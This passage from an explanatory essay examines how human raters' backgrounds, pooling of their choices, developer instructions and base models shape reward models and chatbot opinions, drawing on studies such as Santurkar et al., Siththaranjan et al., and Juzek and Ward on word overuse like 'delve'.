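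Only nine people did the original marking, and nine more checked it, with one checker for Arab culture. The models ranged from small to very capable, so some answers were plainly worse, which made agreement easier. The reported agreement is only between people from the same culture, so it doesn't measure how far an outsider's marks would differ.

There is good evidence that people from many countries want chatbots to be factually accurate. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various chatbot qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little variation. Matching the user's values averaged 54, and those ratings varied much more.

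People who all value accuracy can still disagree about which answer is accurate. But a rater's background doesn't change the speed of the rolling ball or whether a Python function passes its tests. Raters may still have different tastes in comments and coding style. Wang and colleagues did not report NVIDIA's agreement figures by country, so we can't use them to determine how much background matters.

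### How much of the variation lies between groups?

Even in the lynching example, race only weakly predicted an individual's rating. Two White raters picked at random would disagree 48% of the time about whether the reply was unsafe, compared with 44% for two Black raters and 55% for one White and one Black rater.

The share of the variation that lies between groups is

share = 1 − (average variance within groups) / (total variance)

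For a yes-or-no judgement, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion who say yes. It is 0.230 for the White raters and 0.212 for the Black raters, which averages 0.221, and 0.250 for all 48 people together. Race therefore accounts for about 11% of the variance, and the other 89% is among people of the same race. For the default answers in the five-country survey, the difference between Americans and Indians accounts for about 7% of the variation in their choices.

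*GRASP* (2023) reports a similar pattern with another measure, the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement between its members and outsiders. A ratio of 1 means that people agree no more with their own group than with others. Among women from one region, agreement was 0.125 within the group and 0.117 with outsiders, a ratio of 1.06. Among women from another region, the figures were 0.070 and 0.106, so they agreed less with each other than with outsiders. They may have held unusually varied opinions, or some may have rated carelessly.

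Census categories may also miss experiences that affect how people rate answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), age, sex and education did not significantly predict ratings of AI answers, but experience of therapy did. People with less than a year of therapy gave lower ratings.

A table of raters' countries therefore reveals little about any one rater, but it can help predict a pool's average. For NVIDIA's General and Code pools to have the same mix of countries, about 57 of every 100 raters in one pool would have to be in a different country. That change would affect the pool's average only if preferences differed between the countries. Suppose 75% of the General raters prefer the courteous letter, and people in the countries gaining raters choose it 10 percentage points less often than people in the countries losing them. Matching the Code pool's mix would then lower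 the General pool's preference by 5.7 points, to about 69%.

Averages can also hide a minority's losses. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were White Americans, the US population as a whole did slightly better than when the 100 were representative, but non-White people did worse. No model came close to pleasing everyone. Even the one Americans chose most often won only 45% of the time against three others.

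### Why the two NVIDIA vendors' ratings differ

In NVIDIA's data, Scale AI's raters tended to state clear preferences, while Translated's more often gave scores near a tie. Readers could easily mistake this for a difference between Americans and people from other countries.

Wang and colleagues suspect the vendor's training or easier non-English prompts instead. Their own data also gives reason to doubt any simple explanation based on language or nationality. Scores in an earlier NVIDIA dataset, entirely in English, also clustered near a tie, with a standard deviation of 1.72, compared with 1.70 for the non-English ratings.

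The source of the prompts can't fully explain the difference either, because the coding prompts came from the old collection that also supplied the non-English ones, yet the coding ratings clustered at clear preferences. Perhaps the coding prompts were harder, or a failing program is easier to recognize as the worse answer than a clumsy paragraph is. NVIDIA could have checked whether the two vendors' raters judged differently by asking both to rate the same English answers.

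### Could instructions and pay matter more than background?

Raters are doing a job, so they may choose the answer the client seems to want over the one they prefer. If so, Egyptian and Canadian raters would give similar ratings under strict instructions, and the instructions would affect ratings more than the rater's country. None of the studies above tests this properly, because none randomly assigned different instructions or pay to people from the same groups.

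The safety ratings suggest that instructions don't completely remove the effect of background. Black and White raters answered the same detailed questions about the lynching reply but reached different conclusions. Google's in-house experts, who write guidelines for such work, also disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of these, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe.

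Working conditions may still matter. Homan and colleagues found that safety ratings differed most between phases of the project. White raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 7% in the first phase to 13% in the third, and the change among South Asian raters was far larger. But the third phase used different conversations, and all its raters lived in the United States, while the first phase included raters in India. Raters also answered fewer safety questions in the third phase, which alone should have produced fewer unsafe ratings because one "yes" was enough to mark a conversation unsafe. The new conversations were therefore probably more harmful.

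Pay varied widely between projects too. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour, as did Petrova and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 people through a data-labelling platform to make the 233,319 comparisons in a separate dataset, Community Alignment, and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts in this dataset, so researchers can compare the preferences of different groups. But they can't separate the effect of pay from that of country, because the two varied together.

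Quality checks can also hide differences between groups. Homan and colleagues removed 31 raters as unreliable before their analysis. One warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often, although the team also inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand. NVIDIA's filter automatically drops outlying scores, which could include the only score from a country where the blunt letter would be rude.

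## Do the raters' preferences end up in the model?

Preferences that raters share do reach the reward model, and the chatbot's training can then strengthen them. It is much harder to show that a finished chatbot got a particular opinion or favourite word from raters of a particular background, because the best-known studies had to infer who the raters were, and other parts of training can have similar effects.

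### How pooling can hide or reverse a preference

Suppose a developer pools the choices of two groups who disagree about answers A and B. The larger group, with 90% of the raters, chooses A 60% of the time, and the smaller group chooses it 10% of the time. If every rater makes the same number of comparisons, A wins 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% of them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score will be about 0.20 higher than B's.

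If the two groups were the same size, A would win 35% of comparisons and score 0.62 lower than B, so the trained preference would reverse even though no rater had changed their mind.

| Smaller group's share of comparisons | A wins | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 |

Which answer scores higher changes when this group's share crosses 20%. If the group makes up 25% of a chatbot's users but 10% of its raters, the reward model will favour the answer that users as a whole like less. If it makes up 15% of users, a similar shortage among raters changes the gap between the two answers' scores but not which one scores higher.

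The chatbot's training can then turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the ideal end result:

chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × exp(β × score)

Here ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is a number that sets how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B before training, and A scores 0.20 higher. After training, it will give A 55% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 10 and 98% if β is 20. With β at 20, users would hardly ever see B, even though it won 45% of the raters' comparisons.

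The result also depends on how often the chatbot gave A before training. If it gave A only 10% of the time, training with β at 10 would raise that to just 45%, even though the raters preferred A.

### What a reward model learns when it can't see the groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's group and the instructions the rater followed.

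With unlimited data and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often, a reward model trained in the standard way provably ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. Roughly, training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted win rate matches the recorded one, so answers that win more often overall get higher scores.

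The Borda count picks the majority's choice when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose raters compare blunt, courteous and flowery letters to the furniture shop. 60% rank them in that order, and the other 40% put courteous first, flowery second and blunt last. The blunt letter wins 60% of comparisons against each of the others, so its count is 60%. The courteous letter wins 40% against the blunt one and 100% against the flowery one, so its count is 70%. The reward model will put the courteous letter first, although most raters prefer the blunt one.

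This may be a good compromise, because the courteous letter is nobody's last choice. But the developer probably never decided to use this voting rule.

The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the courteous letter least, its count would fall to 40% and the blunt letter would win. A paid rater who will never use the chatbot has little reason to do this, but users who rate answers for free may care more about the outcome.

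Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain ten. Users gain 1.2 units on average when it mentions the grant, but that answer loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 lower than an answer that leaves the grant out.

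Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The standard method ranks answers correctly when raters differ only through random noise that affects every answer alike. Pooling therefore works well when raters make careless mistakes but badly when groups have different needs. Giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because it could give people with extreme views more influence.

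### Opinions in OpenAI's models

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the model's answers get further from the group's in the order of the options. If a question has four options and everyone in a group picks the first, a model that puts all its probability on the second scores 0.67, and one that puts it all on the last scores 0. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model trained only on internet text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also trained with human feedback.

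| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. This shift is relative, because text-davinci-003 matched all the groups in the table less well than davinci did, but the match worsened less for liberals and the wealthy. Part of the decline came from overconfidence. The model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, whereas real liberals disagree with each other. One would expect this from training that turns majorities into near-unanimity.

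Santurkar and colleagues note that the favoured groups resemble the young, degree-holding raters OpenAI surveyed for InstructGPT. But they add that this doesn't establish who rated answers for the models they tested, because OpenAI hasn't made that public. Few of the InstructGPT raters with known nationalities were American, so anyone who attributes a shift in American political opinions to a similar group must also assume that young Filipino and Bangladeshi graduates answer like American liberals.

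Other results also cast doubt on the raters as an explanation. AI21's model trained with human feedback behaved much like the models trained only on text. All nine models represented people aged 65 or over poorly, including those that had no raters, so a shortage of older raters can't be the whole reason. On religion, even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

### Countries and dialects

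Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, extended the question beyond the United States. They compared two base models (models trained only to predict text), Llama 2 and Mistral, with four chatbots that developers had built from them. They gave the models 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had also answered.

Llama 2's answers agreed with Nigerians' slightly more than with Americans', by 2.5 percentage points. The answers of Llama 2 Chat, the chatbot Meta made from it, agreed more with Americans', by 3.5 points. Between the two models, the gap in agreement between Americans and Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points in the Americans' favor, and the gap between Americans and Chinese people grew from 1.4 to 3.1. The gaps with Germans and Australians did not change significantly. The other chatbots showed similar trends.

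Three of the four chatbots learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4, which makes American raters a less obvious cause. Only Llama 2 Chat learned directly from human choices, and Meta kept that data private. GPT-4 had learned partly from people, so human preferences may have reached the other three chatbots indirectly, but their developers had no pool of raters whose mix of nationalities they could change.

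The shift in opinions may have begun before preference training. Developers usually first train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Ryan and colleagues tested this stage with transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Nigerian and Indian English. The original Mistral model guessed the secret word about 8% of the time in each dialect. In one version, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference training afterwards had much less effect. This test measures comprehension, so it doesn't prove that the shift in opinions began at the same stage.

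In the same study, one reward model's bias didn't reach the chatbot. The Starling reward model, also based on GPT-4's choices, scored answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Ryan and colleagues filled in the answers with 181 countries and ranked the countries by score. The ranking closely matched American opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. On average, only Morocco ranked above the United States.

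Yet the chatbot trained with this reward model ranked countries much as its base model, Mistral, did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training didn't include such questions, so the reward model couldn't change the chatbot's answers. A developer's choice of prompts can therefore determine which of the raters' preferences a chatbot learns.

### Did African raters teach ChatGPT to say "delve"?

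In April 2024, Alex Hern argued in The Guardian that African raters might explain why ChatGPT uses the word "delve" so often. According to Willison's (2024) summary of the theory, companies like OpenAI often send rating work to countries such as Nigeria, where wages are low and many people speak excellent English. Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in business English in Nigeria than in England or the United States.

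*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) presents Hern's claim as contrary to evidence from large collections of text. It also quotes speculation that Nigerian raters made ChatGPT's emails too polite.

OpenAI hasn't published where ChatGPT's raters lived, so the theory starts from an inference about their location. None of the InstructGPT raters whose nationalities are known was Nigerian, but nationalities are known for less than half the group.

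In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward report that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words of scientific writing between 2020 and 2024. This increase is good evidence that scientists were using chatbots, but it doesn't show where the chatbots got the word.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers, Juzek and Ward, tested the role of human feedback more directly. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and had them write the rest. One was the base model, and the other had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The second version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model.

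Juzek and Ward think preference training is the most likely cause of the overused words, because they know of no evidence that the other differences between the versions produce them. But Ryan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning had large effects on dialect, so it is a more plausible cause here than Juzek and Ward suggest.

Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the words that the trained Llama model favoured. In the 4,039 choices that remained after careless responses were removed, participants picked the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

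They call this preference highly significant, but the evidence is weaker. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but they tested its estimate of 52.4% against zero instead of 50%, the figure for random choice. The published numbers imply a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be between 49% and 55%.

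If the preference is real, it could affect the model even though it is small. A win rate of 52.4% gives a score gap of about 0.10, and with β at 20, a chatbot that started out neutral would choose the favoured wording 87% of the time.

The experiment did not test the theory about "delve" itself. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained "delve" or any of 20 other words, because readers had begun to associate those words with AI. They kept "nuanced", and participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't.

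The study also had no comparison group in Britain or the United States. Participants may have chosen these words because of their dialect or their age, which averaged 30. Anyone skimming an unfamiliar medical abstract might also take an impressive word as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward leave all these explanations open. Giving the same pairs to readers of the same age in Lagos and London would help separate the explanations.

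### What the base model contributes

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it has learned from a vast amount of text before it is trained on any ratings. Christian and colleagues tested how much of this early learning remains afterwards. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer.

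In earlier work, a reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one based on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten models and 54 versions of the question, those based on Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, and those based on Llama to words about individual achievement. The original Gemma and Llama models already differed in this way before being made into chatbots or reward models.

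Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data. The difference between the two narrowed as training went on, so the preference data had some effect. The gap never closed with about 77,000 comparisons, and removing most of it took about 100,000.

Even that number isn't always enough. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, although that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model. NVIDIA's whole dataset has 40,476 comparisons, so if a developer used it alone, the choice of base model might affect the reward model's values as much as the choice of raters.

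These tests mostly used one-word answers, and the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves were small. A preference for the word "Freedom" may have little effect on a letter about a broken table. But the tests do show that two chatbots can differ in their values even if the same people rated their answers.

### What the developer's rules contribute

Instructions can change ratings a great deal. In one half of the comparisons Anthropic released in 2022, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness.

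Raters' backgrounds are unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the two halves had different prompts and may have had a different mix of raters, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the instructions.

The developer also decides what the instructions should aim for. Chalkidis found that helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness are goals for all six model families, but the documents rarely explain which goal comes first when they conflict. The documents also often leave unclear who made the decision. A rater who must choose between a helpful answer and a harmless one then has to rely on personal judgement.

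If an AI judge applies written principles, any one rater's taste matters less than either those principles or what the judge learned from its training text and from earlier raters.

### Changing whose preferences count

Juzek and Ward suggest recruiting more varied raters or rebalancing the data afterwards. A developer who recruits by quota first decides whom the chatbot should please, then sets each group's share of the comparisons and recruits until every group has filled its share.

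Quotas can be expensive. If a developer wants 500 people from each of two groups, and one group makes up 10% of qualified applicants, it will need about 5,000 qualified applicants. It may also face legal limits on choosing workers by demographic group, as OpenAI said it did in 2022.

Reweighting avoids the extra recruitment. Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, 100 of them from the smaller group, and wants both groups to count equally. It can multiply the training penalty by 5 for each comparison from the smaller group and by 0.56 for each of the others. The result changes from a 55% win for A to a 65% win for B, as it would with equal groups. The cost is a loss of precision:

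effective number of comparisons = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 1,000 weighted comparisons are only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. Each careless click in the smaller group also counts nine times as much as one in the larger group. Neither quotas nor reweighting will help with a subject that the prompts leave out, as the Starling reward model shows.

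A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group. In the example, the larger group's model would score A 0.41 higher than B, and the smaller group's would score B 2.20 higher than A. The developer could then average the two models' scores, look for an answer that both score reasonably well, or let each user choose a model.

Each group's model then has less data to learn from. If 10% of NVIDIA's General comparisons came from one group, that group's reward model would learn from fewer than 1,900 comparisons. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that such a model might reflect its base model more than the group it is supposed to represent. Since most disagreement is within groups, the model for a user's own group may also fit that user poorly.

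Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing anyone's group. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, the range has an average μ and a spread σ, and the chance that raters prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. If A's average is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, A should win 92% of comparisons. If both spreads are 2, it should win only 64%. Training can therefore use a wide spread to represent answers on which raters' choices conflict, and the developer can examine those answers or have the chatbot avoid them.

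They tested this on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, without giving the reward model labels for which instructions applied to each comparison. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the jailbreaks. The best version of the new method cut this to 13.4% by penalising answers with a wide spread of predicted scores, but it scored the more helpful answer higher on only 66.2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

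Without the penalty, this version did worse than the standard model, at 32.1%. The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the method may not work as well when the difference is between groups of raters. A wide spread shows that people disagree, but not who they are or whose view should prevail.

The public can contribute earlier, when the developer writes its rules. The developer could ask a representative group to propose principles, have the group vote on them, and give the winning ones to raters or an AI judge. People could then debate whether a complaint letter should be courteous, instead of leaving that to whoever rates the letters. This requires far fewer people than rating thousands of answers. But somebody still has to combine the proposals, settle conflicts between them and decide what "courteous" means in a particular letter. An AI judge may interpret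 the word differently from the people who voted for it.

### When a representative sample is the wrong aim

All these remedies assume that the raters disagree about something on which their views should count, but the speed of the rolling ball has one correct answer. Suppose only 40% of the public would choose the answer that gives the correct 3.1 metres per second over the better-looking one that gives 3.7. A reward model trained on the choices of a perfectly representative pool would score the wrong answer 0.41 higher. If it were trained instead on the choices of physicists who are right 90% of the time, it would score the correct answer 2.20 higher.

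Increasing the number of representative raters makes this worse. The majority would be right 35% of the time with three raters per item, but only 27% with nine. For questions like this, a developer should choose raters for their knowledge or check the answer with a program.

Representation isn't always the right aim for opinions either. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model matching the public's views perfectly might also reproduce the public's prejudices. They offer their scores as a way to understand models, and advise developers not to treat a closer match as a goal in itself.

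Many prompts call for an answer that is both correct and clear. A developer could ask physicists whether a physics explanation is correct and ask students whether they can follow it, then combine the two marks. This costs more than a single comparison, and the developer still has to decide how much weight to give clarity when the clearest explanation contains a small mistake.
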